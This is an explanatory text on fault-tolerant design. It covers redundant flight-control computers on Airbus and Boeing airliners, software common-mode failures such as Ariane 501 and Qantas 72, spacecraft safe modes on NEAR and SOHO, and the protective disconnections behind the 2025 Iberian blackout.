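On older airliners, rods, cables and pulleys carry the pilots' movements to the hydraulic actuators that move the surfaces on the wings and tail. On a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, which command the actuators. The Airbus A310 of the early 1980s used digital computers only for surfaces such as flaps and spoilers. The aircraft could lose these without much harm, provided they did not move by themselves. The A320, which entered service in 1988, controls all its surfaces electrically. As Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, its computers must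 never send a wrong command, and some of them must always keep working.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation rules require any catastrophic combination of failures to be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would experience such an event about once every 33 years. A separate rule for flight controls requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

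Suppose that a flight control computer stops working once in 10,000 hours, and that every computer works at the start of a one-hour flight. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is:

- one computer: 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times too high
- two computers: (10⁻⁴)² = 10⁻⁸, still ten times too high
- three computers: (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹², well within the limit

The A340-600 has four computers that can control its pitch (the raising and lowering of the nose), and any one of them is enough to fly the aircraft. Traverse and colleagues say that three would meet the safety target. The fourth lets an airline dispatch the aircraft with one computer out of order.

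The result for three computers, like the figures for pressure sensors on a gas platform, depends on the units failing independently. The computers can meet the target only if fewer than one failure in 100,000 disables all three together.

### The A320: two channels that check each other

The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). The elevators are on the tail and control pitch, while the ailerons and spoilers are on the wings. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, describe each computer as two independent computers side by side. A command channel works out where the surfaces should go, and a monitoring channel checks the command channel. Each channel has its own processor, memory, power supply and software.

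ELAC 2 normally moves the elevators. Suppose that a fault makes its command channel order 10° nose-down when 2° is correct:

1. The monitoring channel calculates 2° and finds that the difference is above a set threshold.
2. It checks that the difference lasts long enough to be a real fault.
3. It opens relays that cut off the computer's outputs and puts the actuator on standby.
4. ELAC 1, which has been running as a spare, detects that ELAC 2's "healthy" signal has stopped. It takes over almost instantly, using a second actuator on each elevator.
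5. If ELAC 1 later fails as well, an SEC takes over.

The group is therefore fail-operational even though each computer is fail-silent. Setting the threshold and the waiting time involves the same compromise as setting a trip limit on a gas platform. If they are too tight, small differences between sensors cause healthy computers to disconnect. Looser settings let a wrong command move the elevator for longer, so the designers have to assess how any error below the threshold affects the aircraft's handling and structure.

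To guard against common-cause failures, Airbus had different companies build the two types of computer around different processors, a Motorola 68010 for the ELAC and an Intel 80186 for the SEC. Counting the separate channels, the aircraft carries four software packages, although one could do the job. The computers are in three places, and their cables take different routes, some under the floor and others overhead.

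Having a second type of computer proved useful in service when the air conditioning failed on an A320 flight, the temperature rose, and both ELACs stopped. Traverse and colleagues trace the loss to a component in one batch of ELACs and count it among the cases that justify the second type. They also warn that it is becoming harder to keep the types different. Few companies still make suitable electronic components, so two teams that choose parts independently may choose the same ones. Airbus now has the teams agree to choose different parts.

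### The Boeing 777: three computers with three lanes each

Boeing took another approach for the 777, which entered service in 1995. Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh described it in *Triple-triple redundant 777 primary flight computer* (1996). Three identical flight computers, called channels, each contain three lanes with different processors. In each channel, one lane is in command and the others monitor it or stand by.

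All three channels calculate every command, exchange their results and use the middle value. If a faulty lane in the left channel orders the elevator to 10° while the other channels order 2.0° and 2.1°, the middle value is 2.1°, so the elevator never receives the wrong command. The other two lanes in the left channel then detect the fault and disconnect the faulty lane. One of them takes over, and the left channel resumes operation with two lanes.

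| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Main computers | Two ELACs and three SECs, with two channels each | Three identical computers, with three lanes each |
| What moves a surface | One computer, with others on standby | The middle value from three computers |
| First response to a wrong command | Detect it and disconnect the computer | Outvote it, then replace the lane |
| Processors | Two types | Three types |
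| Software | Four different packages | One program, translated by three different compilers |
| If all the main computers fail | Mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser | Simpler electronics at the actuators, plus cables to the stabiliser and two spoilers |

Voting on the 777 masks a fault before anyone has diagnosed it, which avoids the brief disturbance that Airbus's design allows, but it does not help if all the lanes contain the same programming error. Boeing planned to have separate teams write different programs but dropped the idea, reportedly because the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. Instead, it checked one program thoroughly and relied on the simpler electronics that bypass the main computers.

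### Normal, alternate and direct law

A computer can also work correctly but lack reliable data. As sensors fail, Airbus aircraft switch to simpler *control laws*, which are the rules that turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

In *normal law*, pulling the sidestick back commands a certain load factor, the force that presses people into their seats, rather than an elevator angle. The computers move the elevators to produce that load factor. They also block dangerous commands. On the A320, they limit the load factor to between −1 g and 2.5 g and keep the nose between 30° up and 15° down.

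To do this, the computers need reliable measurements. Three air data and inertial reference units (ADIRUs) supply the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing). When too few measurements agree, the system changes to *alternate law*, in which the stick still commands a load factor but warnings replace most of the protections. If all three ADIRUs are lost, it changes to *direct law*, in which the surfaces follow the stick, much as on a conventional aircraft.

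Alternate law is a fail-soft design, because the pilots can still fly the aircraft but have to do more of the work. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. The crew pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. Alternate law worked as designed, but it left the pilots with a harder task at night with unreliable instruments.

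### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system's required response to a fault depends on how much the pilot can see. Aviation authorities have traditionally sorted low-visibility approaches into categories. The table gives typical European limits.

| Category | Decision height | Visibility along the runway | Usual automatic landing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | at least 550 m | Not needed |
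| II | 100–200 feet | at least 300 m | Not always needed |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, often 50 | at least 200 m | Fail-passive |
| IIIB | Often none | at least 75 m | Fail-operational |

If a fail-passive system disconnects at 50 feet, an airliner descending at its normal rate is about four seconds from the runway. But the pilot has already seen the runway lights and can land by hand or climb away.

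An airliner lands at about 70 m per second, so with 75 m of visibility the pilot sees only about one second ahead and cannot take over the landing by sight. The automatic system therefore has to finish the landing after a fault. Two autopilots can do this if each contains its own command and monitoring channels, because the faulty one disconnects itself and the other continues. Comparing two simple autopilots is not enough. An A320's displays show "CAT 3 DUAL" when the system is fail-operational and "CAT 3 SINGLE" when it is only fail-passive.

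### Ariane 501: two units, one program

Spare hardware does not protect against an error that every unit contains. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 39 seconds after lift-off. It had two identical inertial reference units to measure its motion, one active and one on standby. Both contained software from Ariane 4.

Part of the software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. To limit the processor's workload, the programmers had protected only four of seven similar variables against this error. They believed the other three could not get too large.

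The standby unit failed first, and the active unit failed 72 milliseconds later, in the next data cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, since the spare is probably healthy, but this was a software error, and both units shut down. The calculation that failed served to align the units before launch and had no purpose in flight. The board thought the units could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

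### Do different programs fail independently?

One remedy is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task and the system uses the majority result. If each of three programs fails on one input in 2,500 and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 × (1/2,500)² of inputs, or one in two million. The system would then fail about 833 times less often than a single program.

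In *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Their test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs on which two or more versions failed.

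Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this can happen even if the programmers never talk to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The second term, the variance, is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that 4% of versions fail on each of those, and that none fail on the rest. The average version then fails on 0.04% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.16 inputs in a million, but they actually both fail on 16 in a million, a hundred times as many.

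Algirdas Avižienis, the main advocate of N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed the strict method they recommended and that the programmers were inexperienced. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed that the technique was useless. Their reply is convincing on that point, because the objection may explain why the shared errors were so common but does not justify multiplying probabilities as if the versions were independent.

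Les Hatton used the same data to defend the technique in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997). He calculated that voting among three versions would make a system about 45 times as reliable as a single version. That is far less than 833 times, but more than he thought anyone could achieve by improving one program. The result may not hold for flight software, because errors in very well tested programs may be mostly misunderstandings of the requirements, which separate teams can share.

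Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that program versions can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent, provided the teams use methods that make different inputs difficult. Airbus's approach comes closer to this than three programs written to one specification would, because its SECs have a different specification and simpler control laws. But Briere and colleagues calculate probabilities only for physical faults and assess design faults qualitatively, so the figure of one in a billion does not cover software errors.

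### Qantas Flight 72: wrong data that looked valid

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began to send short bursts of wrong data. The autopilot disconnected and the captain flew by hand. In slides that give an early account of the event, Cousot (2009) points out that the computers on a fly-by-wire Airbus continue to enforce the protections in manual flight. Twice in the next few minutes, the computers pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. People and loose objects hit the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

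The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth* (2011), explains how the faulty data got past the flight computers' checks. The computers received three measurements of the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two suddenly differed from the other measurements, the computers ignored the new values and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

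This filter blocked a single spike. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it. The faulty unit reported an angle of about 50° when the true value was about 2°. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and commanded 10° of nose-down elevator.

All three primary flight computers used the same filter, so comparing their outputs could not reveal the mistake. Separate teams working from this specification would have made the same mistake. The middle value of the three measurements would have stayed close to the true angle. Airbus changed the filter after the accident.

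The bureau found no other case in 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours in which this flaw had pushed the nose down. It could not determine what had triggered the fault in the ADIRU. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist who advised the investigation, told Space.com in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that a high-energy particle had probably caused it. Such a particle can flip a bit in a chip, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

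### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants received minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). A notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. If so, the disturbance came during the step meant to keep the aircraft flying after a fault. The airline's maintenance entry, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identifies ELAC 2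 as the cause.

Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) told airlines that one model of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the world's A320 family.

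For most aircraft this was a quick job. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, with about 550 American aircraft possibly needing the change. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware.

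The solar explanation is doubtful. Dyer says solar radiation was unremarkable on the day of the flight, and suspects a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. That would make the software flaw more worrying, because cosmic rays reach aircraft all the time, even when the sun is quiet. Dyer still thinks the update was necessary, since a strong solar flare can raise radiation levels far above those from cosmic rays.

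A flipped bit alone should not have moved the elevators, because it normally affects only one channel and the outputs of the two should then differ. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not check, and that the software did not keep enough spare copies of critical data. Daniels, a software safety engineer, helped write the landing gear software for the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of each critical value so that it could detect and repair a damaged one. He calls his explanation a guess because Airbus has published no details. Thales, which makes the ELAC, reportedly said it was not responsible for the software for the function in question.

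According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of control in flight. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an email discussion among safety engineers, one participant was astonished that the developers had taken a working system, developed it further and got it wrong. Years of safe flying with L103+ were evidence only about that version, so a new function needed its own analysis of what would happen if its data were wrong.

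EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued on 8 July 2026, continues to ban L104 from the affected aircraft but lets airlines install approved later versions. It still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB has not yet published a final cause.

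## Spacecraft safe mode: a state between operating and off

A spacecraft coasting between planets does not crash if it stops steering, as an airliner would. But it can't simply switch off either, because its batteries would run down, its propellant could freeze, and nobody could go and restart it. Engineers therefore give it a *safe mode*, a reduced state that keeps it alive and reachable until people on Earth have worked out what went wrong. (The pacemaker function called Safety Mode is something different.)

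### What safe mode does

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the version of safe mode that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) builds into most of its probes. The table lists the usual steps for a spacecraft with solar panels.

| Step | Reason | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the stored program and switch off the instruments | Saves power and ends commands that could interfere with the recovery | The main computer and the power switches |
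| Turn the solar panels to the Sun | Recharges the battery | Sun sensors, and thrusters or wheels to turn the spacecraft |
| Hold the temperature | Electronics fail outside their limits, and frozen propellant makes steering impossible | Heaters and a steady orientation |
| Switch to an antenna with a wide beam | Keeps contact with Earth even if the pointing is poor, though data arrive slowly | The radio |
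| Wait for commands | Gives staff time to find the cause | The receiver, and all of the above for days |

Safe mode runs on the main computer, so it cannot start if the power fails completely. A separate *under-voltage response* handles that case. Cassini, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, was powered by three nuclear generators. If one of them short-circuited, the power system would disconnect all three, switch off all nonessential equipment and restart the main computer. The computer would then reconnect the healthy generators and begin safe mode.

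A spacecraft with a broken receiver would wait for commands it could not receive. JPL's probes therefore carry a timer, usually set to several days, that restarts whenever a command arrives. If Cassini's timer ran out, the spacecraft would enter safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command. It would then swap radio parts and antennas in stages, with pauses of five to seven hours, and repeat the cycle until a command got through.

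The planet-hunting satellite TESS spent three days in safe mode in January 2026. According to NASA's *TESS Status Updates* (2026), the satellite turned towards a target on 15 January, but its solar panels did not rotate to keep facing the Sun. The batteries slowly drained until low power triggered safe mode. Observations resumed on 18 January. Briefly's *NASA confirms TESS temporarily felled by command error* traces the problem to a command from the ground. Nothing on board blocked the command, but safe mode limited the damage.

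### NEAR, December 1998: an abort that led to tumbling

On 20 December 1998, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft (NEAR) fired its main engine to catch up with the asteroid Eros. The burn should have lasted 15 minutes and added 650 metres per second to the spacecraft's speed. The burn stopped within a fraction of a second, and soon afterwards NEAR went silent for 27 hours.

The NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) explains that the software stopped the burn if the measured sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 m/s². The jolt of a normal ignition probably exceeded 0.15 m/s², so the trip was spurious. The engine had produced a similar jolt in July 1997, the only other time it had fired in space, but the team had not recognised its significance. The board thought the software should have ignored the accelerometers during ignition, or at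 least used a higher limit.

The abort alone need not have done much harm, because the team had prepared a backup burn for the next day. The script of commands that ran after the abort did more damage. NEAR steered with thrusters during a burn and was supposed to switch back afterwards to its *reaction wheels*, flywheels that turn the spacecraft by changing speed, but the script lacked the command to do so. The 1997 version had included that command, and the board could not establish when or why it disappeared.

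| Time after the abort | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | NEAR starts a 19° turn towards the Sun. Its thrusters set it rotating at about 1° per second |
| 24 seconds | The script cuts power to the thrusters. The wheels take over but cannot stop the turn in time, so the panels swing past the Sun |
| 37 seconds | Contact is lost |
| About 5 minutes | The panels are still not facing the Sun, so NEAR drops to a lower safe mode |
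| 38 minutes | The thrusters, now warmed up, fire to remove the excess rotation |
| 43 minutes | The thrusters keep their power for a few seconds too long. The software, still set to steer with them, turns NEAR towards the Sun and adds rotation again. A second attempt to remove it begins |
| 48 minutes | The second attempt exceeds its five-minute limit. A backup computer takes over and restores steering by wheels |
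| 59 minutes | The voltage drops too low. The power system switches off the data recorders, which erases them |
| 8½ hours | The thrusters make their last attempt to remove rotation |

The switch to the backup computer corrected the script's error, and in simulations NEAR then recovered quickly unless the investigators introduced another fault. The real spacecraft, however, kept firing its thrusters, and whenever an attempt ran over five minutes, the software switched computers again. But both computers ran the same program, as did the two units on Ariane 501, and the board found no sign of a hardware fault.

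After five switches, a rule against endless switching left one computer in charge. Morgan explains that designers commonly limit fault responses in this way so a false alarm cannot trigger them forever. On NEAR, however, the rule also removed the five-minute limit on how long the thrusters could fire. One later attempt lasted more than 1,000 seconds, and NEAR probably used most of the lost fuel in this period.

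In all, NEAR made 15 attempts and used 29 kg of fuel, more than a sixth of what was in its tanks. That fuel could have changed its speed by 96 metres per second, but the spacecraft was tumbling, so the thrusts mostly cancelled out and the net change was only 12 metres per second.

The board ran 128 simulations and found 17 software errors, but could not fully explain why the firing continued. Its best lead was the gyroscopes, which measure rotation and had switched to a coarse, noisy mode meant for fast spinning. The noise could make the software react to rotation that was not there, but simulations reproduced the repeated firing only when the noise was seven to ten times stronger than that measured on NEAR.

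NEAR survived partly because its power system had cut the spacecraft's consumption, and partly because its panels mostly faced the Sun during two quiet periods, each more than an hour and a half long. By the time contact returned, it had settled by itself into its lowest safe mode with a full battery. In this mode it needed to find the Sun but not Earth. It kept its panels pointed at the Sun and rotated around the line between itself and the Sun once every three hours, which swept its antenna past Earth.

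A second burn on 3 January 1999 succeeded, but NEAR reached Eros 13 months late and with about a third of the fuel it would otherwise have had. It then orbited the asteroid for a year (Santo, 2002, *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*). The board judged that without the script error, NEAR could probably have used one of its backup burns and arrived on time.

The team had simulated the burn commands beforehand, but not the abort. When investigators simulated the abort later, the error caused trouble every time. They also found that the safe modes were too complex and that control passed frequently between computers. Complexity matters because fault protection can itself fail. Starfish Space lost contact with its Otter satellite in November 2026, and *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission* (Boyle, 2026) attributes the loss to a glitch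 in the fault protection system.

### SOHO, June 1998: a recovery that went wrong

Six months before NEAR's abort, the European and American space agencies lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory 1.5 million km from Earth. Its safe mode was simpler than NEAR's. A hardwired circuit kept the solar panels pointed at the Sun, using thrusters, Sun sensors and one gyroscope.

SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll around the line to the Sun. Gyro A served the safe mode, Gyro B raised the alarm if the roll was too fast, and Gyro C served the control computer in normal thruster operations. To reduce wear, staff stopped Gyro A when they did not need it, and the software was supposed to restart it if the spacecraft entered safe mode. On 24 June 1998, they used a modified command sequence that stopped Gyro A but did not re-enable the automatic restart. The Joint NASA/ESA Investigation Board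 (1998) reconstructed what followed, in Universal Time:

1. **23:16.** Another faulty sequence had left Gyro B reading 20 times too high, which triggered safe mode. Staff corrected Gyro B but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped.
2. **02:20.** During the recovery, the control computer began using Gyro A. It corrected the reading for a drift that a stopped gyro does not have, and so calculated a slow roll that did not exist. After 14 minutes the false roll had added up to about 0.14°, and the thrusters fired to cancel it. Gyro A could not register the result, so they kept firing, and SOHO really began to roll. Gyro B detected this and triggered safe mode again at 02:35.
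3. **03:53.** Gyro A showed no roll and Gyro B showed some. Staff decided that Gyro B was faulty, switched it off and repeated the recovery.
4. **04:38.** SOHO was now rolling so fast that it could not stay pointed at the Sun, and it entered safe mode a third time. Without a working roll gyroscope, the safe mode could not stabilise it. Contact ended five minutes later.

The staff had evidence beyond the two conflicting readings. The thrusters were firing while Gyro A still showed no movement. SOHO had also stored its last readings from before it entered safe mode, and the written instructions required staff to examine these and confirm that Gyro A was spinning. The board concluded that checking Gyro A at any time in those five hours would have prevented the loss.

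The team had time to check, since the designers intended the safe mode to last at least 48 hours, but they began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. With Gyro A stopped, SOHO was less secure than it seemed, but after the second safe mode it still faced the Sun and had power. A similar shortcut in March had sent SOHO back into safe mode without lasting harm, and the board thought this had made the team overconfident. The staff were also trying to return to a crowded science schedule.

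In *SOHO's Recovery*, Vandenbussche describes how engineers got the spacecraft back. On 23 July, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a radar signal towards SOHO, and a dish in California picked up the echo. SOHO was where the engineers expected it, turning about once a minute. Its spin axis kept nearly the same direction in space as it moved around the Sun, so sunlight gradually began to reach the solar panels for part of each turn. On 3 August, ground stations detected its radio signal again.

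Sending data took at least 105 watts, but the batteries charged only when SOHO used less than 67, so engineers had to alternate between charging and other work. They heated the propellant tank for 275 hours to thaw it, and then had to thaw the pipes. SOHO turned back to the Sun on 16 September and returned to normal operation on 25 September. All twelve instruments still worked after exposure to temperatures from below −120 °C to about 100 °C. Two gyroscopes had already failed, and the third failed in December, so engineers wrote software that could control SOHO without gyroscopes.

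### When safe mode would lose the mission

Even a safe mode that works correctly can come at a bad time. In October 2016, the Juno spacecraft entered safe mode shortly before a close pass over Jupiter. NASA JPL's *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby* reports that safe mode switched off the spacecraft's instruments. Juno was healthy and had another chance to use them at the next pass, 53 days later.

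A probe arriving at a planet has to brake at the right moment or it flies past, and it may not get a second chance to enter orbit. Cassini's burn at Saturn, on the night of 30 June 2004 (US time), was due to last 96 minutes. Staff had sent their last command days earlier, according to Spaceflight Now. Radio signals took well over an hour each way, so if the engine had stopped, a reply from Earth would have arrived after the burn was due to end.

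JPL's fault protection therefore treats such events differently. If a fault interferes with an ordinary program, the spacecraft cancels the program and does not restart it on its own. If the program is critical, the spacecraft pauses it, deals with the fault and then resumes it. In Morgan's account, which draws on Cassini's requirements, completing a critical event takes priority over the safety of the spacecraft until the event is over.

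If Cassini's computer had interrupted the burn after 30 minutes, the spacecraft would have had to recover, restart the engine and burn for at least the remaining 66 minutes. The timeline allowed for this, because later steps, such as turning the antenna back to Earth, would start later if the burn ended late. Cassini also carried a spare main engine.

Restarting an engine after a fault could damage the spacecraft, but at Saturn a permanent stop would have lost the mission anyway. NEAR, by contrast, was approaching Eros slowly enough to try again later, so stopping for a suspected engine fault was a reasonable policy, even though the limit was wrong.

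Mission planners can also limit the harm from a burn that ends early. On 21 November 2026, the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo began a 37-minute burn to enter orbit around Mercury. A software glitch ended the burn early, and Tangermann (2026) reports in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* that it achieved only about 77% of the planned change in speed. When contact resumed after a scheduled break, staff found the probe in safe mode but in a stable orbit. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* explains that the probe had arrived more slowly than planetary probes usually do. It therefore had less speed to lose, which probably helped it enter orbit anyway. The flight team still has to recalculate the probe's series of further burns, because each depends on the one before.

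## Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: protective disconnections that spread into a blackout

When a power station disconnects to protect itself, the others on its grid have to make up for it, whereas a spacecraft that enters safe mode leaves no other spacecraft worse off. On 28 April 2025, so many power stations in Spain disconnected within a minute and a half that the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed, and about 55 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from the association of European grid operators, summarises the official investigation. It describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

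### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Europe's grid uses alternating current with a frequency of 50 cycles per second (50 Hz), and the large generators in conventional power stations turn in step with it. If customers use more power than the stations produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. A power station in Germany can therefore help cover a shortage in Spain, as long as the lines between them can carry the power.

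Voltage is more local and depends largely on *reactive power*. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains this as energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment 100 times a second without doing useful work. Coils, such as those in motors, store energy in a magnetic field, and capacitors store it in an electric field. One takes in energy while the other releases it, so they can cancel out. By convention, coils consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage.

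A power line both produces and consumes reactive power. Its production depends on the square of the voltage, which changes little, and its consumption depends on the square of the current. For example, a line that produces 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) might also consume 60 Mvar when it carries 800 amperes. If the current halves, the line consumes only 15 Mvar, and the surplus of 45 Mvar raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines therefore tend to cause high voltage, so operators often switch some off at night to make the others carry more current.

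Reactive power does not travel well. The amount that flows along a line is roughly

*Q* = *V*ᵣ(*V*ₛ − *V*ᵣ)/*X*

where *V*ₛ and *V*ᵣ are the voltages at the sending and receiving ends and *X* is the line's reactance, which grows with its length. For a 100 km line with a reactance of 30 ohms and 400 kilovolts (kV) at the receiving end, moving 100 Mvar takes a voltage difference of 7.5 kV. Over 400 km it takes 30 kV, which is more than half of the entire range Spain permits on its main grid (380 to 435 kV). The equipment that controls the voltage therefore has to be close to where the problem is.

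### Safe for the power station, harmful to the grid

High voltage can break down insulation and destroy electronics, and low frequency can make turbine blades vibrate until they crack. *Protective relays* guard against such damage by measuring voltage, current or frequency and opening a circuit breaker when the value passes a set limit, sometimes after a delay. The disconnected power station is then in a safe state, and its owner can restart it later.

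The first large disconnection in Spain came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada that collected power from several solar and wind plants tripped on high voltage. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) records that the plants had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar. The lost power did little harm, because Spain's exports to France fell by about 450 MW and the frequency recovered in about three seconds. But no nearby equipment replaced the lost 165 Mvar of absorption quickly enough. The lines also carried less current, so they consumed less reactive power. Both effects raised the voltage at the remaining plants and brought their relays closer to tripping.

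### Ninety seconds

Half an hour earlier, the grid had begun to oscillate. From 12:03, power and voltage swung about every 1.6 seconds. Investigators traced this oscillation to the electronic controls of a renewable plant. From 12:19, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe about every five seconds.

The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, damped both oscillations by reducing exports to France and reconnecting ten lines that it had switched off. This reduced the current on each line, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected eight *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped too low during the oscillations. They switched five reactors on between 12:26 and 12:28. At 12:30 the voltage was within limits and falling.

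| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | The voltage starts to rise. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones supplying 208 MW disconnect or cut output. Local networks draw 317 MW more, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | The transformer near Granada trips, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
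| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:18 | The voltage passes 435 kV, and many more plants disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The frequency falls below 49.5 Hz, and automatic systems start to disconnect pumps and then customers |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open. The lines to Morocco have just opened too |
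| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

The three large losses came to 2,010 MW, about 8% of Spanish demand. France and the rest of Europe supplied the missing power at first, and Spain was importing 3,807 MW by 12:33:19.6. By then the Spanish generators had fallen too far behind the French ones to stay in step. This loss of synchronism made power surge back and forth across the border. Less than a second later, 5,587 MW was flowing from Spain to France. Relays on the border lines detected the swings and opened the breakers, which cut Spain and Portugal off but kept the disturbance from spreading to the rest of Europe.

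The direct-current link kept sending about 1,000 MW to France while Spain was short of power, because Red Eléctrica had set it to a fixed flow to damp the oscillations.

The panel could not determine why most of the plants in the 928 MW group disconnected. pv magazine reports that several owners said they had no fault records, and that local network companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW.

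### Limits, settings and switches

Most European countries keep their 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report, explains that Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which a plant could disconnect was therefore zero for some plants and 5 kV for others. With an upper limit of 420 kV, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

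Many plants disconnected before the grid voltage reached that limit. Bialek notes that voltages on the transmission grid stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, after all three large losses. Some owners had set their relays to trip below the required voltage, and some relays acted instantly, so even a brief spike could disconnect the plant. Other relays measured the voltage in the plant's own network, behind a transformer, where it could be too high while the main grid was still within limits. For the grid, many of these disconnections were spurious trips. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants, whereas a spurious trip of one gas valve does not usually make the next valve close.

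Renewable plants also had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If plants absorb 20 Mvar for every 100 MW they produce, cutting their output by 500 MW removes 100 Mvar of absorption, even though no relay has tripped. Their electronics could have adjusted the absorption to the voltage, as larger renewable plants in Portugal do, but Spanish rules did not yet allow it.

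That left the job mainly to conventional power stations. Bialek counts only ten that were providing this service (the Spanish government lists eleven), and few were in the south-west, where most of the solar plants are. Several absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Bialek and pv magazine say they delivered less than 75% of the required amount, but ENTSO-E's slides refer to a rule that plants meet the requirement at least 75% of the time. Spain imposed no financial penalty for falling short.

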